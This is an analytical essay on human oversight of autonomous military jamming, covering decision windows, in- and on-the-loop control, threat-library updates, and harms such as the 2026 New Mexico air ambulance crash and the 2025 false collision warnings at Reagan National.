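# Human oversight of autonomous jamming: when a person should check a machine's decision to jam, and what the check costs

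## How a jammer makes a decision, and where a person can intervene

Electronic warfare is the military use of electromagnetic energy, chiefly radio waves and radar, to find an opponent, hinder or deceive the opponent's equipment, and keep one's own equipment working when the opponent does the same. In jamming, its best-known form, a jammer transmits energy to stop a receiver from using the signal it needs. Engineers are moving more of the work of jamming into software, which can pick out a signal, identify its likely source and select a countermeasure faster than a person can read a screen. The decision to jam therefore consists of several decisions, and which of them a person should check before the jammer transmits depends on what each one involves.

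In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the shared doctrine of the US armed forces, electronic warfare has three divisions. Electronic attack uses electromagnetic energy to disrupt, deceive or damage an opponent's systems. Jamming belongs here, and so do high-power microwave weapons and missiles that home on a radar's transmissions. Electronic support is listening: a unit searches for emitters (anything that transmits, such as a radar, a radio or a drone's control link), then identifies and locates them for immediate use. Electronic protection keeps friendly equipment working despite interference, for instance with a radio that changes frequency. (The writers of US doctrine now prefer "electromagnetic" to "electronic"; manufacturers mostly keep the older word.)

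The Joint Chiefs of Staff class self-protection jamming, such as a ship jamming the seeker of an incoming missile, as defensive electronic attack because it sends energy into someone else's receiver. People often mistake it for electronic protection. The distinction matters in practice because a jammer, unlike a receiver that only listens, can disrupt any vulnerable receiver its energy reaches, including ones its operator doesn't know about.

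The engineer Karen Zita Haigh explains in *Cognitive RF Systems* (2026) that a radar receives echoes of its own signal, so a radar jammer tries to confuse the returning echo, whereas a radio receives someone else's transmission, which a radio jammer overpowers. A radar's transmitter and receiver are usually in the same place, so finding one also locates the other. On a radio link the receiver is at the far end, so a jamming unit that has located the transmitter may still not know where the receiver it needs to jam is.

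The US used electronic attack on a large scale in its January 2026 operation in Venezuela. Navy EA-18G Growlers, which are built for electronic attack, suppressed and destroyed air defences, and the Venezuelan operators learned of the attack only when their radar screens went dark, according to Defense One's *Navy EA-18Gs over Iran, Venezuela show rise in aerial electronic attack* (2026). A jammer's decisions are easier to see in a smaller example.

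### One encounter, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a supply convoy is driving past a town. An uncrewed aircraft flies ahead of it, carrying a receiver and a jammer. The receiver picks up a radio signal that was not there a minute ago.

Detection comes first, and every later step depends on it. The software has to separate the signal from noise and from other transmissions. There are many of these near a town, because civilian and military users increasingly transmit in the same or neighbouring bands. Haigh gives a petabyte a minute as an example of the data such systems have to handle, and nobody proposes that a person should listen to all of it.

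Next the software identifies the emitter. It measures the signal, compares it with known examples and might report an 85% probability (an assumed figure) that the signal is a drone control link. This identifies the type of equipment, but not who is flying the drone or why. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that opponents use commercial equipment to hide among civilians, so the same kind of link could control a drone spotting for artillery or one inspecting power lines for the town's electricity company. Recognizing intent is harder than classifying the signal, and Haigh lists the two as separate functions.

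A person or a machine must then decide whether to jam this link. The decision depends on whether the drone is hostile, whether friendly troops or the town's ambulances rely on the same frequencies, and whether a commander has put those frequencies on a restricted frequency list, which names frequencies that friendly forces may not jam without special permission. Most of this evidence comes from flight plans, orders, maps and camera images, so a jammer with only its own receiver does not have it.

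If the answer is yes, the next step is to choose a response. The convoy could jam, wait or take another road. Jamming involves further choices of technique, direction, strength, duration and intended effect. In US doctrine, an attack may degrade a system, disrupt it temporarily, deceive its operator or destroy it, and denial can range from partial and temporary to complete and permanent.

Then the jammer transmits. This is the first step that affects anyone outside the aircraft, and the first that an opponent's listening equipment can detect. Until this point, an error made in an earlier step has only wasted time, but now it harms other people.

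The effect of jamming is hard to judge because it occurs inside someone else's receiver. If the drone stops and hovers, it may have lost its link, or its pilot may have told it to hover. A trained operator may also evade the jamming by changing frequency. The jammer's software compares what it expected with what it observes and adjusts. In an interview for JED's *FTCN Replay* (2026), Haigh called this kind of continuous monitoring critical and said that armed forces have historically lagged in doing it.

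Finally, the jammer has to stop when the threat has gone, or when the jamming is not working or is hurting the wrong people. The software can recognise the first two cases from the signal it is attacking, but it needs information about receivers it was not targeting to recognise the third.

### Choosing a target and choosing a response

A person could intervene at any of these points, but some are more worth a person's time than others. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides a useful dividing line, the choice of target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and decide when to fire.

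The same division between choosing a target and choosing a technique suits the convoy. Once a person has decided that the link is hostile and that jamming it is acceptable, they can add little to the choice of technique. Haigh counts more than a thousand controllable parameters in a single transceiver, with decisions due in milliseconds or less. Setting them poorly mostly makes the jamming fail. Jamming the wrong target is more serious because it brings down the electricity company's drone, and a better technique only makes that mistake worse.

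The technical choice of how to jam partly determines the harm. A strong signal spread over a wide band will reach receivers in the town that a narrow, directed one would miss. Automatic selection of a response is therefore safe only within limits on band, direction, power and duration that a person has set with the surroundings in mind. Within those limits, it is reasonable to let the machine choose.

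The Department of Defense counts an operator as having selected a target if they chose an individual target or a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not if they chose only a general class or type. By this standard, an officer who orders a jammer to "jam that link" has selected a target, while one who orders it to "jam every link of that type" has left the selection to the machine. The second order may still be sensible, but it depends much more on the identification step.

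### Stored libraries and systems that learn

A traditional jammer goes into action with a library that pairs each known signal with a response. To build the library, aircraft and ships record an opponent's signals, and analysts and engineers at specialised facilities analyse them and work out how to counter them. TWZ's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare Could Revolutionize How America Wages War With Radio Waves* illustrates the weakness of setting equipment in advance with the Shrike, an American missile of the Vietnam War that homed on radars. Engineers set each seeker for particular radar bands before flight, so a pilot who met a radar in another band had the wrong missile. The US Navy ended up with ten subvariants and sent out aircraft carrying a mixture.

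Cognitive electronic warfare is an attempt to shorten that cycle, eventually to the length of a mission or less. Its software interprets signals, chooses responses and learns from their results during the mission. In the JED interview, Haigh contrasted this with the static AI models that scan luggage at airports, which apply what they learned before installation, whereas a cognitive system detects that a response has failed and tries another. She treats the difference as a matter of degree, ranging from lookup tables that suit known conditions, through systems that take the mission into account and adapt to changing conditions, to systems that cope with unknown ones.

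She describes one way a system can learn in flight on a small computer. Engineers train a large neural network before the mission to extract useful features from raw signals, and then freeze it. During the mission, only a small, fast model on top of it retrains, from a single example if necessary. After trying a few countermeasures against a few emitters, the system can estimate how well the untried combinations would work. It has to learn from so little data because an unfamiliar radar mode may prove fatal before anyone has observed it twice.

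The two designs create different problems for human oversight. With a library, a person can examine each pairing of signal and response before the mission, without time pressure, but the jammer may meet a signal that is missing from the list or easily confused with an entry. A learning system may use a pairing that did not exist at take-off. Haigh concludes that testers must validate the learning process rather than the finished model, because the model changes after deployment. That seems right, but it means that whoever signed off the system before the mission approved a way of reaching decisions without seeing the decisions themselves.

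Learning and autonomy are separate properties. A system that follows a simple lookup table can act without a person's approval, even though a system that learns can be made to wait for approval every time. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

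### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for who makes the final decision describe a person's place in a decision loop. With a human in the loop, the jammer does not transmit until a person approves that action. With a human on the loop, it transmits on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without further intervention once somebody has switched it on.

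The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the American categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is loose for semi-autonomous weapons, which need a person to select the target but may time their own attack. A jammer could therefore qualify as semi-autonomous without anyone approving the moment it transmits. Even when humans are out of the loop, people may still have made decisions about the weapon's use. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

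Manufacturers use the words more loosely. BAE Systems, which makes electronic warfare equipment, classes what it calls "autonomy-enabled" systems as on the loop and says they are therefore not autonomous weapons. But the Department of Defense counts weapons that an operator only supervises as autonomous, because they can select and engage targets without further input. BAE Systems also writes that its self-protection systems respond significantly faster than any human could. If so, the supervisor of such a system cannot prevent the first mistaken transmission, but can cut it off or prevent the next one.

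The hardware doesn't determine which label applies, either. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", and the aircraft can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final call on whether to attack. Whoever writes the operating procedure can put the person in the loop or on it. An opponent can also take a supervisor who is on the loop out of it, by breaking the supervisor's own data link to the convoy's aircraft, if the jammer carries on without that link.

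### Verifying, approving and monitoring

Terms such as "human in the loop" don't describe what the person does in the loop. An example is the moment in the convoy scenario when the software proposes to jam.

Suppose an officer sees "hostile drone link, 85%" on a screen and presses a button to approve the jamming. The officer is in the loop and will carry some of the responsibility, but the only evidence the officer has is the machine's own conclusion. If the software has mistaken the electricity company's drone for a scout, nothing in this procedure will reveal the mistake.

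Verification means checking the proposal against evidence that could show it to be wrong. The officer compares the transmitter's position with the map, asks whether any friendly unit or local company has a drone up, and looks at the camera picture. The evidence needs to be independent of the system that made the proposal. Haigh recalled in the JED interview that researchers in 2017 fooled a stop-sign recogniser by putting sticky notes on the signs. A supervisor who saw only that model's output would have been fooled too, but looking at the road would have revealed the mistake. Each check uses up some of the decision window, the period between the first sign of a signal and the last moment at which jamming it still helps.

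In the third version, the jammer starts by itself while the officer monitors the drone and the radio traffic from the town. When the ambulance service loses radio contact, the officer stops the jamming. This monitoring shortens the harm but cannot prevent it, and it works only if the officer can tell that the ambulances have lost contact. An officer whose display showed only the drone link would see that the jamming had worked, but not that it had cut off the ambulances.

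So a rule that a human must be in the loop ensures only that someone approves the decision to jam. That person can verify the decision only if they also have independent evidence, time to consult it and real freedom to refuse. Verification can also happen without anyone in the loop during the mission, as when an analyst checks a library entry months earlier. But the analyst can check only what the signal is, not who will be using it in a particular place on a particular day.

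### What the 2026 tests automated

In July 2026 two American companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, announced a live test that shows how much the word "autonomous" can cover. The test connected DiSCO, L3Harris's system for sharing and managing information about the spectrum, to Hivemind, Shield AI's software for flying uncrewed aircraft. According to L3Harris (2026), the aircraft "detected, analyzed and responded to electromagnetic threats without human intervention".

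Aircraft sensed and characterised unknown threats and shared the data through DiSCO. Hivemind, on board an aircraft called Green Wolf, then responded by steering the aircraft that followed through a safe zone. Green Wolf carried electronic attack equipment, but the companies report no jamming. An L3Harris (2026) announcement in March had described a simulation of the same combination, also with safe zones and manoeuvres but no jamming. On this evidence, the companies automated detection, at least part of identification, and rerouting, which sends no energy into anyone's receiver. If the software misread a signal, an aircraft would take a needless detour or fly into danger. Rerouting did not require a decision about whether attacking the emitter was lawful or sensible.

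In a separate US Army experiment, which L3Harris (2026) described in April, several uncrewed aircraft carried Deceptor, the same small electronic warfare payload that later flew in the July test. The system detected and located radio threats, combined the data from several sensors and jammed the threats. L3Harris calls the capability autonomous and says that it aims to reduce the burden on operators, but does not say whether a person approved the targets. The published description therefore fits both what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous jammer, for which a person picks the targets, and an autonomous one, for which the software picks them.

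## How much time there is for a human decision

Whether a person could have approved the targets in the Army's jamming experiment depends first on the length of the decision window, W, which closes once jamming would no longer help. A human check fits only if everything that must happen before the jamming works takes less time than that:

sensing + sending the request + reading it + deciding + replying + taking effect < W

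The person accounts for only part of this total, and a slow machine can use up the available time before it requests a decision. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 crash in Arizona, where one of Uber's self-driving cars hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software took 6 seconds to recognise the pedestrian and did not determine that it had to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before the collision. Distance also adds delay. A request sent through a geostationary satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, and the reply takes about as long.

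W is also uncertain because it depends on what the opponent does next. A jammer must estimate the time left when it chooses between asking a person and acting.

### Reacting, understanding and judging

People respond fastest when they know what is coming and have only one possible response. The time they take is called simple reaction time. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 people to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after a correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Woods and colleagues estimate that noticing the bull's-eye took about 131 milliseconds and moving the finger took the rest. Other large studies found averages between 233 and 397 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues think slow test equipment explains some of the spread.

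The participants in that experiment didn't have to decide anything, so a quarter of a second is a fair figure for an officer who presses "approve" as soon as a request appears, without checking it.

Public figures for how long officers take to understand a jamming request are hard to find. The nearest well-measured case is automated driving, where a car that reaches its limits signals the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 such takeovers in which the mean time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. The measured time ends at the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, whether or not it was the right one. The time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, so most of the variation probably comes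 from how long they take to understand what is happening.

The average takeover time is a poor guide for a designer, because some drivers take much longer than the rest. Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver a predicted takeover time plus a buffer. But they also found that warning drivers too early makes matters worse, since drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm. A jammer that requests approval at the first hint of a signal would have the same problem. The officer would have more time to decide, but more of the requests would be false alarms.

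People take longer to understand a situation than to act on it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7, and another in which their awareness of the situation was best with 16 to 30 seconds. Mutzenich and colleagues, who write about remote operators of driverless vehicles, cite a driving study by Lu and colleagues (2017) in which people's awareness of the traffic layout levelled off after 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An officer supervising a jammer probably has a harder task, because radio signals are invisible, whereas most people have watched traffic all their lives.

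People can have minutes to judge a threat and still get it wrong. In July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the aircraft for a fighter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy's inquiry found that seven minutes passed between when the ship first detected the aircraft and when it shot it down. The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was fighting gunboats and heeling over in an emergency turn.

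Captain Carlson, on a nearby ship, the Sides, used the same few minutes better. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that he pointed his missile radar at the aircraft to see whether it would react as a fighter probably would. It did not react that way, was climbing steadily, and was transmitting nothing typical of an F-14, so he concluded that it was an airliner. He kept this conclusion to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Enough time makes a good judgement possible, but the result still depends on which evidence the person looks for and whom they tell.

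Stopping an attack can also be slow, even though pressing a stop button takes a fraction of a second. When the US Navy shot down one of its own jets, somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain, who oversaw the engagement, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after it was first reported. For those who plan to put a person on the loop, that delay is a more useful warning than laboratory figures.

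### Four decision windows

To apply the test, suppose the jammer needs 5 seconds to sense and identify a signal and 1 second to send its request. The officer takes 20 seconds to read the request and understand the situation, then 10 more to decide. The reply takes 1 second and the jamming takes 3 to have an effect, for a total of 40 seconds. These times are all assumptions, as are the speeds and distances in the cases below. The 20 seconds for understanding comes from the driving research, and 10 seconds for deciding is short compared with the time Rogers took.

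| Case | Window | Does a 40-second check fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Radio that changes frequency 100 times a second | 10 milliseconds per hop | Not for each hop, but it can for the engagement |
| Missile at 300 metres a second, first seen at 24 kilometres | 80 seconds | Yes, for one or two missiles |
| Drone at 20 metres a second, first seen at 2 kilometres | 100 seconds | Yes, if the evidence is at hand |
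| Jamming mission planned six hours ahead | 6 hours | Yes, many times over |

Many military radios change frequency rapidly, or "hop", to avoid interception and jamming. At 100 hops a second, each hop lasts 10 milliseconds. An officer who reacted in 250 milliseconds would press the button to jam 25 hops late, and one who spent 40 seconds checking would be 4,000 hops late. *Speak Over the Noise*, by the US Navy officer Posey (2023), is right that this kind of hopping can be too fast for human thought.

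But nobody needs to approve each hop. The officer can decide once whether to jam this radio network until the convoy has passed the town. If that takes ten minutes, the officer can have several minutes to decide on the engagement as a whole. The 10-millisecond deadline then applies only to keeping up with the signal, which is part of the choice of technique, where a person has little to add. The officer would need to decide again if the network changed hands or the jamming began to affect someone else.

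A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 24 kilometres in 80 seconds. The time to decide is shorter, because jamming has to work before the missile arrives. If jamming no longer helps in the last 20 seconds, that leaves 60 seconds, enough for a 40-second check.

A faster missile may not leave enough time for a human decision. The naval history blog Station HYPO compares the Exocet missiles that hit the US frigate Stark in 1987, which took almost two minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, with the newer Kalibr, which could cover the same distance in 45 seconds. The Exocet's speed was therefore about 300 metres a second, as in this case. At the Kalibr's speed, 24 kilometres would take 29 seconds. However, the Iraqi aircraft had behaved in a confusing and threatening way for an hour before the attack on the Stark, so the crew had much longer than two minutes to decide what they would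 do if a missile came.

The number of missiles matters as well as speed. If several appear together and one officer spends 30 seconds checking each in turn, jamming takes effect after 40 seconds against the first, 70 against the second and 100 against the third. Even with the full 80 seconds available, the third check is too late.

The drone is much closer than the missile when the receiver picks it up, but it is so slow that it takes 100 seconds to arrive. If it is a scout, the time to decide may end when its camera can make out the convoy, which is after 50 seconds if the camera can do that from one kilometre away. An officer with a map, a camera picture and a list of expected flights could check the drone in that time. Finding out from the electricity company whether it is flying a drone would probably take longer, so the officer needs that answer before the convoy sets off.

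According to Haigh, planning before a mission takes minutes to days, while decisions during the mission take seconds or less. When hours are available, a person can read the whole plan, question it and send it back.

Software can leave more of that time for checking. In DASH 3, a US Air Force planning experiment, people typically took about 19 minutes to draw up a course of action, and 48% of their options were viable, according to Nellis Air Force Base. Machines took under a minute, and 97% of the best machine's options were viable. That compares the best machines with typical people, and Breaking Defense (2026) notes that planning algorithms made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. Someone also has to read the machines' options. *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that machines in the previous experiment, DASH 2, generated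 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

But a person who checks the decision six hours ahead relies on evidence that will be six hours old when the jamming starts, and any permission given before a mission has the same kind of limitation.

### Why threat libraries fall behind

Long windows do not help if the jammer cannot recognise the signal. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, examined how long it takes to add a new signal to the library that an aircraft carries. The researchers did not time the work themselves, so their figures are estimates from the people responsible for each step of how long it usually took.

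An aircraft or other sensor first has to record the signal, which takes days to months because the opponent must transmit it while the right sensor is nearby. Analysts then need one to four days to examine it and about a month to assemble what is known about the emitter. Programmers take six months on average to write the new library file, though they can do it within a week. Testing an update takes another six months for the F-35 fighter and twelve for the older F-16, and loading it onto the aircraft takes about three days. Urgent updates can skip some of the early steps if the intelligence already exists. Even so, Vedula and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes several weeks or more, and often months or years.

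They consider an update cycle of a year or more good enough for radars that change slowly. But radars whose signals are set in software can produce a waveform that nobody has recorded and then switch to another. Identifying a radar from a library is, in their words, "a memory game", and it fails when the library has no record of the waveform. They conclude that aircraft need to update within seconds to minutes against the most advanced radars.

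In 2021, a RAND team used an imagined attack on Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to estimate how long updates would take. Under the existing process, loading a finished library file onto one type of aircraft could take 72 hours and keep each aircraft on the ground for several hours. With automated updates that people oversee, the best time falls to minutes. With cognitive electronic warfare, it falls to seconds, but the aircraft's operator is then the only human in the loop. When the team made these estimates, nobody had yet trained such systems on large amounts of real data.

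Developers now describe in-flight learning as an existing technology. In *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (The Strategist, 2026), an author whose company works on cognitive electronic warfare writes that its threat models change by the hour, while traditional ones commonly get quarterly updates.

RAND's figures strongly support faster updates but only weakly support removing the person who approves the jamming. Most of the delay comes from waiting for signals, writing software and testing it, and none of these steps would be shorter if a commander gave up the right to approve each engagement.

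Faster updating changes what that person has to do. The automated process saves time partly by having analysts do the usual intelligence vetting afterwards. In the slow process, several specialists examine a library entry before a pilot relies on it. When the aircraft learns in flight, the operator may be the first person to see the new identification, with seconds to question it. Vedula and colleagues also describe a hypothetical Arctic crisis in which forces cannot tell real threats from deceptive signals. They expect accuracy to be a bigger problem there than speed, and a quick update based on a false signal would spread the mistake.

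### Does the person set the pace?

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues more broadly that AI can cut the time for observing and interpreting almost to nothing, but that "the cycle runs at human speed" as long as a person makes the decision. An opponent who lets machines decide would then be faster by orders of magnitude.

The author's main evidence comes from cybersecurity. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and less than a day in 2026. Requiring a reviewer to approve every repair delays each one. The author accepts limits to the argument, wants people to keep making most decisions, and would treat reversible actions differently from irreversible ones.

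For jamming, the claim is true only when each new action needs a new human decision. In the radio case, an officer spends 30 seconds on one approval, and the machine then follows the signal for ten minutes, through 60,000 hops. The approval delays only the start of the jamming. Whether the officer can keep up depends on how often the target changes, so an opponent could exploit the arrangement by changing targets instead of frequencies. If a different drone took over the scouting every 20 seconds, and each one needed its own 30-second check, the officer would never catch up.

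Removing the officer's 30-second check would cut the time needed to start jamming from 40 seconds to 10. If the window is between 10 and 40 seconds, such as the faster missile's 29, the jamming would arrive in time only without the check. In a shorter window, even the machine alone would be too late. In a longer one, the jamming arrives in time with or without the officer, although it may achieve less if it starts later.

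An opponent's automation does not always shorten the time for a human decision, so a writer in The Cipher Brief goes too far in saying that full human control against an opponent at machine speed "guarantees we lose". A missile does not fly faster because its owner has automated the decision to launch it, and a drone two kilometres away still has to cover that distance. Automation does shorten the time when each side is adapting to the other, as when a radar changes its signal as soon as jamming begins. Even then, a person may have time to decide whether the radar is a proper target, provided that the machine can still recognise it after the change.

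### Fast decisions that algorithms already make

Against people who want to keep AI out of combat decisions, Haigh argues that armed forces have long relied on algorithms for fast decisions. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, she says that previously unseen emitters can be lethal in less than a minute. She complains that many people are too quick to say "we will never let AI make decisions in the field", even though they already use the Kalman filter, which she counts as machine learning.

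A Kalman filter estimates something that instruments measure imperfectly, such as an aircraft's position. It predicts where the aircraft will be at the next radar measurement, then combines the prediction with the measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. It repeats these steps for each new measurement without an operator approving them.

In an interview on *From the Crows' Nest*, the podcast of the electronic warfare association the Association of Old Crows, Haigh said that crews cannot directly measure how well a radar is tracking its target, so they infer it with decades-old algorithms. She expects trust in newer systems to grow gradually, as it did with those algorithms. On a conference panel reported by Naylor Network, she compared the newer systems to cruise control, which drivers once distrusted. Drivers now miss automatic braking when their cruise control lacks it.

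Haigh's examples show that speed and automation are not objections in themselves, but they are less relevant to choosing a target. If a Kalman filter places an aircraft 50 metres from its true position, the next few radar measurements correct the estimate. A jammer that has mistaken the electricity company's drone for a scout gets no such correction, because the drone loses its link just as a hostile one would.

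The US Navy drew a similar line in the 1980s. A naval officer who knew the Vincennes' Aegis air-defence system told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that it was "all automatic with one exception", the identification of aircraft, which commanding officers decided. Reserving this decision for a person did not save the airliner, as Haigh's supporters could fairly point out, although another person, Carlson, identified it correctly.

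Her point about unfamiliar emitters is harder to answer. The 40-second check fits in a window of just under a minute but not in one of 20 seconds. The software is also more likely to misidentify a signal that nobody has recorded, so the officer may have the least time when a check would be most useful. If the window is too short, the crew has to rely on the permissions set for the jammer before the mission.

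## Which jamming decisions can do serious harm

Relying on permission given in advance carries little risk for some kinds of jamming. For example, jamming a radio that nobody is using only wastes some power and perhaps reveals the jammer's position. A jamming decision is high-stakes if a mistake could kill people, cut off a service they need, cripple friendly forces or widen a war. People made the decision to jam in nearly all the cases known to have caused harm, so these cases are evidence of how dangerous jamming can be, but not of whether machines would make better or worse decisions.

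### Five properties of a high-stakes decision

Five properties of a planned transmission help predict the harm it could do: who depends on the jammed signal, how far the effect spreads, how long it lasts, whether anyone can undo the consequences, and how an opponent may interpret the transmission.

A drone's control link usually serves one pilot and one aircraft, while a satellite navigation signal such as GPS serves anyone with a receiver, including people who don't know they depend on it. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur reports a UN disarmament researcher's warning that disruption can leave aid workers, peacekeepers and emergency services without reliable navigation and communications. It can also affect mobile networks, public transport and financial systems.

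How far jamming spreads depends on the jammer's power and direction, and on the strength of the wanted signal. Signals from navigation satellites are extremely weak. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, compares their strength to that of a couple of light bulbs, and they weaken as they travel more than 20,000 kilometres to Earth. A jammer that drowns them out for a small drone can do the same to an airliner overhead, which has no hills or buildings to shield it.

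The effect can also outlast the transmission. IATA, the airlines' trade body, examined about 370,000 flights for its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) and found that aircraft receivers often needed more than 30 minutes to recover. Ten minutes of jamming could therefore leave a crew without satellite navigation for forty minutes. At an assumed speed of 800 kilometres an hour, an airliner would cover 400 kilometres during a 30-minute recovery.

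A jammed radio usually works again once the jammer stops, but the harm to people who needed it in the meantime may be permanent. If the convoy's jammer silences an ambulance's radio for five minutes, a patient could die in that time.

Finally, an opponent sees only that some equipment has stopped working, and has to guess why. Operators whose radar screens go dark, as the Venezuelans' did, may assume an attack has begun even when the jamming had a lesser purpose.

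The five factors should not be averaged, because jamming that is brief, narrow and invisible to the public is still high-stakes if it might lead a nuclear power to think it is about to lose its missiles.

### How a brief loss of navigation can kill

On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Two pilots and two flight nurses died. The aircraft had left Roswell shortly before midnight to collect a patient near Ruidoso, according to UKFSC's *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* (2026). The weather was good enough to fly by sight, but there was no moon. Soon after take-off, the crew reported losing GPS. Air traffic control told them they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude, then gave them headings to fly.

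Federal investigators say that the jamming caused the GPS failure and that pilots had received advance warning of it, according to Funk (2026), *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*. The preliminary report leaves open whether the jamming caused the crash. In July, the U.S. Department of the Interior wrote in *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) that the jamming "may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation capability". The airport's weather equipment was also out of service that night, which ruled out an instrument approach, and the crew eventually asked to land by sight, according to AVweb's *NTSB*.

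Even so, the case shows how a temporary effect can have a permanent result. Suppose an aircraft is descending through mountains at 1,000 feet a minute (an assumed rate). Thirty seconds of confusion about its position use up 500 feet, which may be all the height it has to spare. If so, the signal would return too late to help. At cruising altitude, the same half-minute would probably require nothing more of the crew than a call to air traffic control. The harm depends on when the jamming reaches each aircraft, and the person operating the jammer may not know any aircraft is there.

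People, not software, planned the jamming in New Mexico, and the published warning suggests that the military had considered other users of the signal. Another approval before transmission might therefore have changed nothing. A quick way to stop the jamming might have been more useful. The flight reconstruction in AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in King Air Crash* (2026) includes requests to halt it from air traffic controllers, who knew that an aircraft was in trouble but could not turn off the jamming themselves.

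### False collision warnings at Reagan National

In early March 2025, pilots near Reagan National Airport in Washington received false commands from their collision-avoidance equipment. This equipment exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and issues a command if it calculates that a collision is imminent. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), citing a briefing by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), count ten such commands and three abandoned landings. The affected aircraft included airliners and Coast Guard aircraft. Five weeks earlier, 67 people had died near the same airport when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided.

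The FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the warnings to a counter-drone system the Secret Service had activated at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for a particular range of frequencies, with filters to keep energy out of neighbouring bands. It concluded that the Secret Service had operated the system outside those limits, and said it had received no notice of the activation.

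At a Senate hearing, Senator Ted Cruz blamed improper testing by the Secret Service and the Navy. He said the Navy had used the same band as the collision-avoidance equipment, although the FAA had warned both organisations against it. The FAA's acting head confirmed this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to the AirlineGeeks headline *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

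The link to counter-drone equipment is therefore well supported but disputed, and the link to jamming in particular is weaker. In mid-April the House Democrats were still asking which equipment the Secret Service had used, whether it was meant to detect drones or stop them, and whether the activation was a test. A radar that only searches for drones also transmits, so it too could interfere with other equipment.

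According to the FAA, people activated the system, and these sources contain no evidence that software chose the moment. The case is a reason to doubt that human approval is enough, because the interference happened despite agreed limits, a duty to give notice and an earlier warning about this band. The operators may also have had no sign that anything was wrong, because the false warnings appeared in cockpits and not on their own displays.

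A false command from collision-avoidance equipment can be worse than losing the equipment altogether. A crew that loses it knows to look out of the window and ask the controller for help, but a crew that receives a false command has only a few seconds to obey. In crowded airspace, obeying could take the aircraft towards another one.

### Interference with aircraft and ships

Much of the wider problem is jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation. Spoofing is the transmission of counterfeit signals so that a receiver calculates a false position or time. Many published figures combine jamming and spoofing.

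IATA's provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights, compared with 39.9 in 2023 and 28.1 in 2021, based on data recorded by the aircraft. That rate rose by 43% between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, airlines' reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* (2026). Some of the difference may be because crews have become more willing to report incidents, so the recorded losses are probably the better guide to how much jamming has grown.

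The interference is widespread. On 25 November 2026, the European Union's aviation regulator listed 43 regions of airspace with significant interference in the previous week, including those of Ankara, Helsinki, Bangkok and Mogadishu (EASA, 2026). Six countries around the Baltic reported nearly 123,000 disrupted flights between January and April 2025 and blamed Russian transmitters, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*.

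Spoofing commonly makes the ground-proximity warning system use a false position and tell the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe height. Some crews obey. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) lists climbs not coordinated with air traffic control among the side effects, along with aircraft straying from their routes. Other crews learn to disregard the warning. Hunt quotes the president of the international pilots' federation, who fears that pilots will lose trust in critical safety systems, and a commercial pilot who says that crews sometimes have to silence the alarm. That habit could last much longer than any jamming, and it would matter most when the warning is correct.

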